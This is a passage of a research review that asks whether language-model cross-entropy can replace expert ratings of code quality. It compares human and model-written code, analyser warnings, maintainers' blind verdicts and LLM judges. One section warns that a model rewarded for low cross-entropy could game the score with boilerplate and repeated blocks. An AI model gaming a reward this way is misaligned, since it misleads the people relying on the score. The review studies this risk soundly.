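When the researchers replaced names and literal values with placeholders for their roles, such as "function" or "parameter", the exceptions disappeared and human code had the highest cross-entropy in every language. In Python, its cross-entropy was about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.82 for ChatGPT and Qwen and 0.75 for DeepSeek. ChatGPT's varied names had raised the cross-entropy of its code, although the code's structure was regular.

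These figures show how repetitive each author's code is, but a company would score everyone's code with the same model, so Improta and colleagues also tested each n-gram model on the other authors' code. The table gives the perplexity of human code, and the values for models trained on human code follow from the cross-entropies above.

| Language | Trained on human code | Trained on model-written code |
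|---|---|---|
| Python | 33 | 88 to 89 |
| Java | 20 | 45 to 55 |
| C | 24 | 96 to 143 |

Training on model-written code instead of human code raised the score of human code by 1.2 to 2.6 bits per token. The reverse swap raised the score of model-written code much less, so models trained on human code predicted model-written code fairly well. The n-gram model trained on ChatGPT's Python even predicted DeepSeek's functions better than ChatGPT's own, with a perplexity of 30.6 on DeepSeek's and 38.3 on ChatGPT's.

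Part of this asymmetry may come from the data. The human functions were about twice as long, so the n-gram models trained on them learned from more text. The human functions also contained more distinct tokens, 70,542 in Python compared with an average of 62,060 per language model. The language models' prompts contained only a description and a signature, so the models could not use the names and conventions of the surrounding project. A neural scorer with thousands of tokens of context might treat the two kinds of code more equally, or less equally if the same company made both the scorer and the model that wrote the code.

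### Defects in predictable code

Improta and colleagues then used static analysers such as PMD, which check code without running it, to look for problems in the same functions. The table compares human code with DeepSeek's, which was the most predictable in the study.

| Language and author | Cross-entropy in bits | Functions with a defect warning | Functions with a security warning |
|---|---|---|---|
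| Python, human | 5.06 | 55.5% | 5.6% |
| Python, DeepSeek | 4.31 | 61.0% | 8.0% |
| Java, human | 4.33 | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| Java, DeepSeek | 3.43 | 69.9% | 19.6% |
| C, human | 4.61 | 45.9% | 8.9% |
| C, DeepSeek | 3.69 | 49.3% | 9.1% |

In every language, a larger share of DeepSeek's functions had a warning of each kind, even though they were much shorter. ChatGPT's Python was the least predictable of the four authors' but had the smallest share of functions with a defect warning, 38.8 percent. Cross-entropy would therefore have been a poor way to rank the authors by defects.

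The warnings are a crude measure, though. Nearly half of the warnings for human-written Python came from one rule against using parts of a class marked as internal, which open-source developers often do deliberately. For all three language models, the most common Python warning was for unused arguments, which are untidy but often harmless. In C, human-written code had 13,565 serious security warnings, while the language models had between 5,941 and 11,491 each.

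Within each author's code, cross-entropy was only weakly related to defect warnings once the researchers controlled for the number of lines, and the direction of the relationship depended on who wrote the code. They measured cross-entropy with placeholders in place of names. In human code, higher cross-entropy went with very slightly more warnings, with rank correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. In Python, the correlation was −0.18 for DeepSeek and −0.14 for Qwen, so their more predictable functions had more warnings. Much of DeepSeek's most predictable code was class scaffolding that served little purpose, and much of Qwen's was boilerplate with unused arguments.

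The language models in this study are old, and newer ones may write differently. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 600 tasks on which the older models had tended to produce similar problems. Its functions were 79 to 99 percent as long as the human ones, depending on the language, and its mix of defects resembled the human mix. Improta and colleagues did not report its cross-entropy. If newer models also vary their structure more, the gap in predictability may have narrowed.

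### Maintainability and readability formulas

Model-written functions did better than human ones on the maintainability index, a formula that combines three measures of code. Improta and colleagues used Microsoft's version, which runs from 0 to 100:

index = (171 − 5.2 × ln V − 0.23 × C − 16.2 × ln L) × 100 / 171

L is the number of lines, C is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the code, and V is Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of symbols. Halving both V and L raises the index by (5.2 + 16.2) × ln 2 × 100 / 171, or about 8.7 points, regardless of the code's quality. The language models' average advantage was 7.9 points in Python, 6.9 in Java and 10.2 in C. Improta and colleagues therefore attribute this advantage to shorter code rather than better engineering.

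The maintainability index favoured human code in a test on whole projects. In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 20 models developed existing Python projects through up to 20 rounds of changes. Each of the 100 tasks started from an old version of a project, and the goal was to pass the tests of a version that was on average 233 days newer. On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human developers on Pylint, which checks style conventions and common errors, but all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index.

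The models also changed fewer lines than the developers had. Chen and colleagues suggest that people used the extra lines to organise the code better. A developer who creates a separate function for new logic adds lines to the project but keeps each function shorter than a model does by squeezing the logic into an existing one. This could explain why brevity helped the models when they wrote single functions but not when they changed whole projects.

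Readability formulas show a smaller difference. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared human solutions to 2,735 Python tasks with solutions from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6. Of these tasks, 1,000 came from real projects and 1,735 from the programming site LeetCode. The researchers scored the solutions with a readability formula they built from 360 snippets that people had labelled readable or not. The formula reproduced about three-quarters of those labels.

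The models' code scored higher than the human code in 57 percent of comparisons on the project tasks and 51 percent on the LeetCode tasks. GPT-5's code scored higher in only 42 percent of the LeetCode comparisons. Two of the researchers then read 1,000 pairs to find out why the lower-scoring version was harder to read. The most common problems were missing comments and inconsistent style in the lower-scoring human code, and needless complexity and redundant comments in the lower-scoring model code.

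These faults would probably affect cross-entropy differently. Inconsistent style should raise it. Redundant steps may be easy to predict, in which case they would lower the average, as pasted copies do. If comments are removed before scoring, the score would not reflect missing or redundant comments. Ye and colleagues did not calculate a language model's cross-entropy, so these are only predictions.

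Independent experts did not rate the generated code in any of these three studies. The studies relied mainly on analysers and formulas, some of them designed for human-written code.

### Maintainers' verdicts on generated changes

Project maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, provide evidence closer to expert judgement. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes by language models. The changes were attempts to fix real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks fixes with automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by people, all of which the projects had already accepted. They did not know who had written each change.

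The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes. This is a useful measure of how much such verdicts vary, although the maintainers may also have applied newer standards to old code. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68 percent, so a raw rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the model-written changes that passed the tests.

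Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The news site The Decoder stresses that many rejections were for functional errors. Cross-entropy might help detect code that ignores conventions, but the experiments on bugs and their fixes showed that it is a weak guide to whether code works.

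The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models had one attempt each, whereas a developer would normally revise a change after feedback. METR therefore does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable changes.

Whether an open-source project accepts a change is a less reliable measure of code quality than these blind reviews. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier findings that projects accept changes by AI agents less often than changes by people. But *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected changes by agents and found clear technical failures in only 36 percent. Another 31 percent were rejected for process reasons, such as duplicating another change, and the remaining 33 percent had no visible explanation.

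Acceptance does not guarantee quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 accepted changes in which agents had tried to make software faster. Nine of the changes brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. A study that correlated cross-entropy with acceptance would therefore be using a noisy measure of quality.

### Language models as judges

Expert ratings are expensive, so researchers often use a language model to rate quality instead. Those ratings would be a poor way to validate cross-entropy if the model also gives higher ratings to text it can easily predict.

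*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge on pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already picked the better one. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5 percent of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5 percent of the time.

The researchers could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, so they looked for an explanation in six open models. Most of them favoured answers with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. For most, this preference changed little when the judge had written the answer itself. A judge may therefore favour its own answers mainly because they are familiar. If so, it would also favour similar answers from other models.

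Perplexity explains only part of a judge's preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had models compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge leaned towards the English answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a judge may also favour models from its own family because their answers really are better.

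Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models selected constraints for a story from a shared list, then judged sets of selections that included their own. Because the list was shared, the wording did not reveal which model had chosen each set. When the judges did not know who had made each selection, they no longer favoured their own. This fits the idea that the preference comes from wording, although the task differed from ordinary judging in other ways. Judges also gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, even when the label was false.

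All of these experiments used ordinary language, so the size of any such bias on code is uncertain. But if a model's ratings agreed with cross-entropy, a shared bias toward familiar code could be the reason. Ruling this out would require human ratings.

### The score as a target

Using cross-entropy as a target means selecting the version of the code that scores lowest or rewarding a model for writing code that scores low. Both methods lower the score by changing the code, whereas ordinary training changes the model to lower its cross-entropy on existing code.

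Choosing code by a weak measure brings little benefit. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The Dillmann study's results implied a correlation of about −0.15 between cross-entropy and a good rating after controlling for size. If that held among ten versions of the same class, choosing the one with the lowest cross-entropy would improve the expected rating by 0.15 × 1.54, or about 0.23 standard deviations. If the relationship that Improta and colleagues found in DeepSeek's Python held instead, the same rule would favour versions with more defect warnings. Both correlations come from comparing different pieces of code, so they may not apply to versions of the same one.

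In the experiments described earlier, Kovačič's group used total surprisal to choose among versions of a program, and Archibald and Thijssen's agent used average surprisal as one of three parts of its score. Neither experiment trained a model to minimise cross-entropy.

A model trained to lower the score could learn any habit that does so, including easy ones such as repeating blocks and adding standard boilerplate. Tests would catch broken code but not working code that was tedious to maintain. Improta and colleagues recommend that training reward error handling and secure default settings as well as correctness. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) describes research on making generated code more readable as very limited, and notes that developers with different experience want different things.

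The scorer could also change over time, because developers publish generated code that then becomes training data for later models. If a future scorer learned mostly from such code, the n-gram results suggest that it would give the same human code worse scores than current models do. The size of this effect in neural models is unknown.

### Human and generated code in one test

Researchers would need both cross-entropy and expert ratings for a mixture of human-written and model-written code to find out whether cross-entropy can replace experts on today's code. Improta and colleagues had cross-entropy for both kinds of code but no expert ratings. METR had blind verdicts from maintainers on both kinds but did not report cross-entropy. The Dillmann study had cross-entropy and expert ratings, but only for classes from older open-source projects.

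A test that mixes human-written and model-written code could easily mislead. Suppose half of the code is model-written, cross-entropy and expert ratings have a correlation of −0.3 within each half, and the model-written code has a lower average cross-entropy by two within-half standard deviations. The overall correlation then depends on how experts rate model-written code compared with human-written code.

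| Average rating of generated code | Overall correlation |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower than human code | +0.13 |
| The same as human code | −0.21 |
| One standard deviation higher than human code | −0.51 |

In the last case, cross-entropy would look like a fairly good measure of quality, mostly because it differs between human-written and model-written code. If experts came to prefer human code, the same score would rank the mixture in the wrong order. Researchers should therefore report the correlation separately for each author, human or model, as Improta and colleagues did for defects.

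Researchers could run a first test on METR's reviews by calculating the cross-entropy of the changes and controlling for their length. With only 47 human-written changes, though, a correlation within that group would have to exceed about 0.29 to be statistically significant. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that could supply more detailed judgements, for which more than 20 maintainers defined what makes a change acceptable in their projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each change against weighted criteria and gives zero to any that fails an essential one. Researchers could use the separate criteria to check whether cross-entropy tracks style, correctness or neither.

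## Whether cross-entropy adds anything to other automatic measures

A company that wants a cheap substitute for expert reviews could count lines, run a code analyser, train a classifier on existing ratings or ask a language model to rate the code. Cross-entropy is worth using only if it matches expert ratings better than these measures do, or improves the match when combined with them. It is hard to judge this by comparing results from different collections of code, because the raters, rating scales and code length all differ. The 304 public classes from the Schnappinger dataset allow the fairest comparisons, since researchers have tried almost every kind of measure on them.

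### Static measures

A static measure is a number calculated from source code without running the code. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) compared several static measures on the 304 classes. It counted a class as maintainable if the experts' consensus was "strongly agree" or "weakly agree", which left about 66 classes (22 percent) as unmaintainable.

Two of the measures were Microsoft's maintainability index and CodeHealth, which for Java combines 25 kinds of code smell. Two more came from SonarQube, a widely used code analyser that estimates how long a developer would need to fix each violation of its rules. SonarQube divides a file's total repair time by the estimated time needed to write the file, at about half an hour per line, and grades the file on this ratio. The table also includes a line count and AdaBoost, a classifier trained on the ratings.

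| Measure | AUC | Share of unmaintainable classes found | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, using 33 code metrics | 0.97 | 81% | 83% |
| CodeHealth | 0.95 | 77% | 89% |
| Number of lines | 0.95 | 71% | 87% |
| Maintainability index | 0.89 | 55% | 64% |
| SonarQube, total repair time | 0.86 | 50% | 75% |
| SonarQube, ratio | 0.60 | 12% | 11% |

CodeHealth and the line count separated the two groups equally well. At the chosen limits, CodeHealth found about four more of the 66 unmaintainable classes, with a similar number of false alarms. Its limit was the tool's default score of 9, whereas the limit of 275 lines came from earlier work on the same classes. CodeHealth also lists the smells it found, which gives developers something to fix.

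All three researchers disclosed ties to CodeScene. Tornhill founded the company and is CodeHealth's main developer, Borg leads the company's research, and Ezzouhri was an intern there. They published the result for line count even though it makes CodeHealth look less impressive.

Borg and colleagues stress that CodeHealth outperformed the average expert, whose AUC was 0.83. Line count also outperformed the average expert, but doing better than a single expert is much easier than replacing a panel.

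SonarQube's ratio did badly because it is too harsh on short files. The experts considered one five-line class maintainable, but SonarQube gave it a D on a scale from A to E. The class had three minor violations with a total repair time of 35 minutes, and SonarQube estimates that five lines take 150 minutes to write, so the ratio is 35/150, or 0.23.

The same repair times were much more useful before SonarQube divided them by size, because total repair time and the experts' objections both grow with the length of a file. Cross-entropy is also an average, so it has a similar disadvantage on these classes. Total surprisal would probably have a much better AUC, but mainly because it grows with length.

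### Classifiers trained on expert ratings

A classifier learns from rated examples which features go with good ratings. The first classifier for these ratings used five code metrics, chosen from 132, and had an AUC of 0.82. *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger’s Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction* repeated the work with an open-source tool in nearly 20,000 runs and also examined the influence of class size. The AdaBoost classifier in the table comes from this replication and combines 150 simple classifiers, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Its AUC is 0.97, compared with 0.95 for the line count.

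Schnappinger, Zachau and colleagues (2022), in *A Preliminary Study on Using Text- and Image-Based Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on the code itself instead of on metrics, using the 304 public classes and 70 commercial ones. Their most successful text classifier was a support vector machine, an older method that fits a boundary between two groups of examples. Its input was a list of word weights for each class, with high weights for words that were frequent in that class and rare in the others.

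They also tested whether three neural networks already trained on large amounts of text or code, BERT, RoBERTa and CodeBERT, could predict whether a class had the best possible rating. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the support vector machine scored between 0.61 and 0.66 for readability, understandability and complexity, while the three networks scored between −0.05 and 0.04.

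Schnappinger and colleagues mainly blame the networks' input limit of 512 tokens. The researchers had to split long classes into pieces and give every piece the rating of the whole class. A class of 2,000 tokens, for example, becomes four pieces. If its rating is poor because of one tangled method, three of those pieces may contain ordinary code labelled as bad. A piece also doesn't show how long the class was. Current models accept far longer inputs, so this failure is weak evidence about what they could learn from the same ratings.

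The results for the 304 public classes can be compared with those of Dillmann and colleagues, because both studies predicted whether the experts' consensus was the best possible answer. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Statement | Guessing | Cross-entropy | Number of lines | Support vector machine using words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 60.2 | 62.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
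| Meaning is clear | 51.3 | 65.7 | 79.9 | 82.0 |
| Complex | 59.5 | 64.2 | 83.6 | 77.1 |

The last column has a margin of error of about 10 points because each test used only about 61 classes, so the word-based classifier and the line count are roughly equal. Both are well ahead of cross-entropy. The word-based figures may also be too high, because the researchers shuffled the classes without separating the projects. A word-based classifier can learn the vocabulary of Art of Illusion, the project with most of the worst classes, and give a low rating to any class that uses it.

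A support vector machine trained on pictures of the code also did well, predicting complexity correctly for 84 percent of the classes in the larger dataset. The researchers had shrunk long classes to fit pictures 680 pixels square, which often made the code too small to read. The size of the text still showed how long a class was, so the classifier may in effect have been counting lines.

### Language models asked to rate code

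Language models can also rate code directly. Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, using a benchmark called CoReEval. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated 656 pieces of code in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. People had already rated all the code for readability. The researchers varied the prompts and the randomness of the output, which produced 1.4 million ratings.

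The models were more lenient than the human raters, rating 65 percent of the code as readable compared with 44 percent. For CUDA the figures were 49 and 16 percent. The models also ranked the code poorly, which leniency alone would not explain. Their rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.25 for Java and approximately zero for Python and CUDA. An older readability model by Scalabrino and colleagues, based on measurable features, reached 0.27 for Java.

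More elaborate prompts did not help. A plain request had an average error of 0.89 points on a five-point scale. The error was 0.93 with instructions to reason step by step, 1.04 with instructions to simulate a panel of experts, and 1.08 with rated examples. Telling the model to answer as a student or as a senior engineer made almost no difference. The choice of model mattered more. The four large models had average errors of 0.56 to 0.71, and the six small ones had average errors of 0.72 to 0.86.

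Ouédraogo and colleagues also tried listing criteria that developers value, such as shallow nesting and a natural reading flow, in the prompt. This changed the models' explanations but didn't make their ratings more accurate overall. For ordinary Java code, the share of explanations that mentioned nesting rose from 12 to 85 percent, but the average error over all the code rose from 0.98 to 1.00. The error fell only for Java test code, from 0.88 to 0.84. The models also disagreed more with each other, with the standard deviation of their scores for the same piece of code rising from 0.13 to 0.22.

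The study found almost no correlation between the randomness settings and the scores. The average score therefore stayed about the same, but repeated ratings of the same code could still have varied more at higher settings.

All ten models are now old. In October 2026, Wang and Barr tested GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a plain CoReEval prompt that lists six criteria, and averaged three ratings for each item. The table shows rank correlations with human readability ratings. For each dataset, the figure for Wang and Barr's own model comes from a version trained without that dataset's ratings, but they had used all six datasets to choose the model's features.

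| Method | 304 Schnappinger classes | 100 Virginia snippets | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of logical lines (fewer is better) | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Scalabrino's readability model | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Posnett's formula | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Wang and Barr's model | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

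No published result seems to give cross-entropy's own rank correlation with these readability ratings, so it has no row in the table.

The newer models do much better than those in CoReEval. On 200 Java methods also in CoReEval, they reached correlations of 0.47 and 0.49. On a set that mixes Java, Python and CUDA, they reached 0.48 and 0.52, but some of that may come from differences between languages. Both people and models tend to rate CUDA code lower, which raises the overall correlation even if a model cannot tell which of two CUDA programs is better.

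On whole classes, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest correlation of all, but its lead is small. The 95 percent interval for Wang and Barr's model runs from 0.55 to 0.70, so 304 classes are too few to separate the best methods with confidence. Posnett's formula, which dates from 2011, came close with three simple measurements:

z = 8.87 − 0.033 × V + 0.40 × L − 1.5 × H

probability that the code is readable = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

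V is Halstead volume, L is the number of lines, and H is the entropy of the characters, which Gurov measured for single lines of code. The formula gives a higher chance of being readable to code that puts less on each line. For example, an eight-line snippet with a volume of 200 and an entropy of 4.5 has z = −1.28 and a 22 percent chance of being readable. Spreading the same symbols over twelve lines raises the chance to 58 percent.

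GPT-6.1 Sol did badly on the short Virginia snippets. One reason may be that its prompt covered structure, nesting and length, which hardly vary between snippets of three statements. In one example, the students' average rating put a snippet at the 15th percentile. GPT-6.1 Sol listed its short variable name, unexplained numbers and true-or-false arguments, and long final line, but still gave it 18 out of 20, which put it at the 85th percentile. Wang and Barr chose this example to show the weakness of direct ratings, so it is not typical, but it shows that a model can list the faults in code and still score it highly.

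### Calibration to individual developers

If a language model is consistently more lenient than a developer, a simple correction can bring its ratings closer to that developer's. Hiraki, Hamamoto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Personalization of Code Readability Evaluation Based on LLM Using Collaborative Filtering*, using 200 Java methods that nine people had rated from 1 to 5. They had ChatGPT 3.5 rate the same methods, then built a model for each person that predicted the person's rating from ChatGPT's rating and measures such as line count and cyclomatic complexity.

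A new developer would have to rate many methods before such a model could work. Hiraki and colleagues borrowed a solution from online shops, which recommend products that similar customers liked. They compared people's ratings of 30 methods, found the rater most similar to the target person and used that rater's model to predict the target person's ratings of 60 other methods.

| Method | Average error in points |
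|---|---|
| ChatGPT's rating without correction | 1.05 |
| Correction based on a randomly chosen rater | 0.92 |
| Correction based on the most similar rater (Euclidean distance) | 0.82 |
| Correction based on the most similar rater (cosine similarity) | 1.09 |

More than half of the improvement from 1.05 to 0.82 came from correcting towards any human rater. The rest came from choosing a similar rater, and only when similarity was measured by Euclidean distance rather than cosine similarity. Cosine similarity compares the pattern of ratings but ignores their overall level, so it treats ratings of 1, 2 and 1 as identical to ratings of 2, 4 and 2, though the second rater is far more generous. Euclidean distance treats these raters as different, which may be why it worked better.

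An error of 0.82 is quite good given how much the raters disagreed. The ratings for a single method had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so even predicting the group's average for every method would give an average error of about 0.7 points if the ratings followed a bell curve. But the study had only nine raters and reported no correlations, so calibration may have corrected the overall level of the ratings without improving how they ranked the methods. The same correction would work with cross-entropy in place of ChatGPT's rating, though nobody seems to have tried it.

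### Judgement and prediction

A prompt that asks a language model to rate a class can specify readability or ease of change, list the criteria that matter to a team, and let the model reason before it answers. Cross-entropy is calculated without any such question, so the score is the same whichever property the user cares about. For example, pasting a copy of a method into a class lowers the class's cross-entropy, whereas a model told to look for duplication can flag the copy.

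Surprisal can in turn reveal problems that a judge misses. In one experiment, Wang and Barr took classes from well-maintained Java projects and made them harder to read in 13 ways. One way was to rewrite ordinary numbers in hexadecimal, which turns 86400 into `0x15180`. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, lowered its score for only 42 percent of the classes changed in this way, while Wang and Barr's model, which includes the surprisal of literals, did so for 95 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol was better at detecting bad names, lowering its score in 99 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for Wang and Barr's model.

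Language models acting as judges tend to prefer text they find predictable, so adding cross-entropy to a model's rating could count the same preference twice.

Cross-entropy does have practical advantages over direct ratings. In Wang and Barr's tests, a direct rating used an average of 1,245 tokens, including 1,083 for the prompt, and they asked for three ratings per item. Cross-entropy needs one pass over the code and no generated text. With a fixed open-weight model and the same settings, it gives practically the same result every time, whereas the provider of a closed model may change or withdraw it. Cross-entropy also needs no prompt, so nobody has to choose between wordings that produce different ratings. Finally, each token has its own surprisal value, which shows where a high score comes from. A line count shares the first three advantages and takes even less computation, so only the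 token-level detail sets cross-entropy apart from it.

### Tests of combined measures

Most of the evidence that surprisal can add something comes from Wang and Barr. Character entropy was the second most useful of their candidate features, but it dropped to 39th once they added surprisal at names, literals and other specific places. Surprisal apparently contained much of the same information in a more useful form.

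Removing the four traditional features, such as operators per line and the length of the longest line, from Wang and Barr's model lowered its average rank correlation by about 0.18, twice as much as removing the five surprisal features. Surprisal mattered more for recognising deliberately worsened code. The full model gave the worse version a lower score for 94 percent of the Java changes and 88 percent of the Python changes. Without surprisal, those shares fell to 74 and 73 percent. However, the changes were artificial, and the test compared two versions of the same class, which is where surprisal tends to work best.

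*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* combined whole-file perplexity with CodeHealth and the number of lines to predict whether a language model would break a program while refactoring it, not to predict expert judgements. CodeHealth ranked first in importance and perplexity second in all five decision trees, but the trees had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than chance, so the ranking means little. The paper states that CodeHealth carried about 3 to 10 times as much predictive information as perplexity or size, but by its own importance figures, CodeHealth was only 1.4 to 7.3 times as important as perplexity. All the programs had 60 to 120 lines, which limited how much size could add to the prediction.

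Nobody seems to have tested whether cross-entropy improves CodeHealth's agreement with experts, or a language model's direct rating. For ordinary linear correlations, a formula shows how much a second measure could add:

R² = r² + (1 − r²) × p²

If one measure has a correlation of r with the ratings, and a second has a partial correlation of p with them after controlling for the first, the best linear combination of the two has a correlation of R = √(r² + (1 − r²)p²). GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the readability ratings of the 304 classes. The Dillmann study's results implied a partial correlation of about 0.15 in size between cross-entropy and maintainability ratings, after controlling for the number of lines. If the partial correlation were the same size after controlling for GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings instead, the combined correlation would be 0.66. Reaching 0.70 would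 require a partial correlation of about 0.34.
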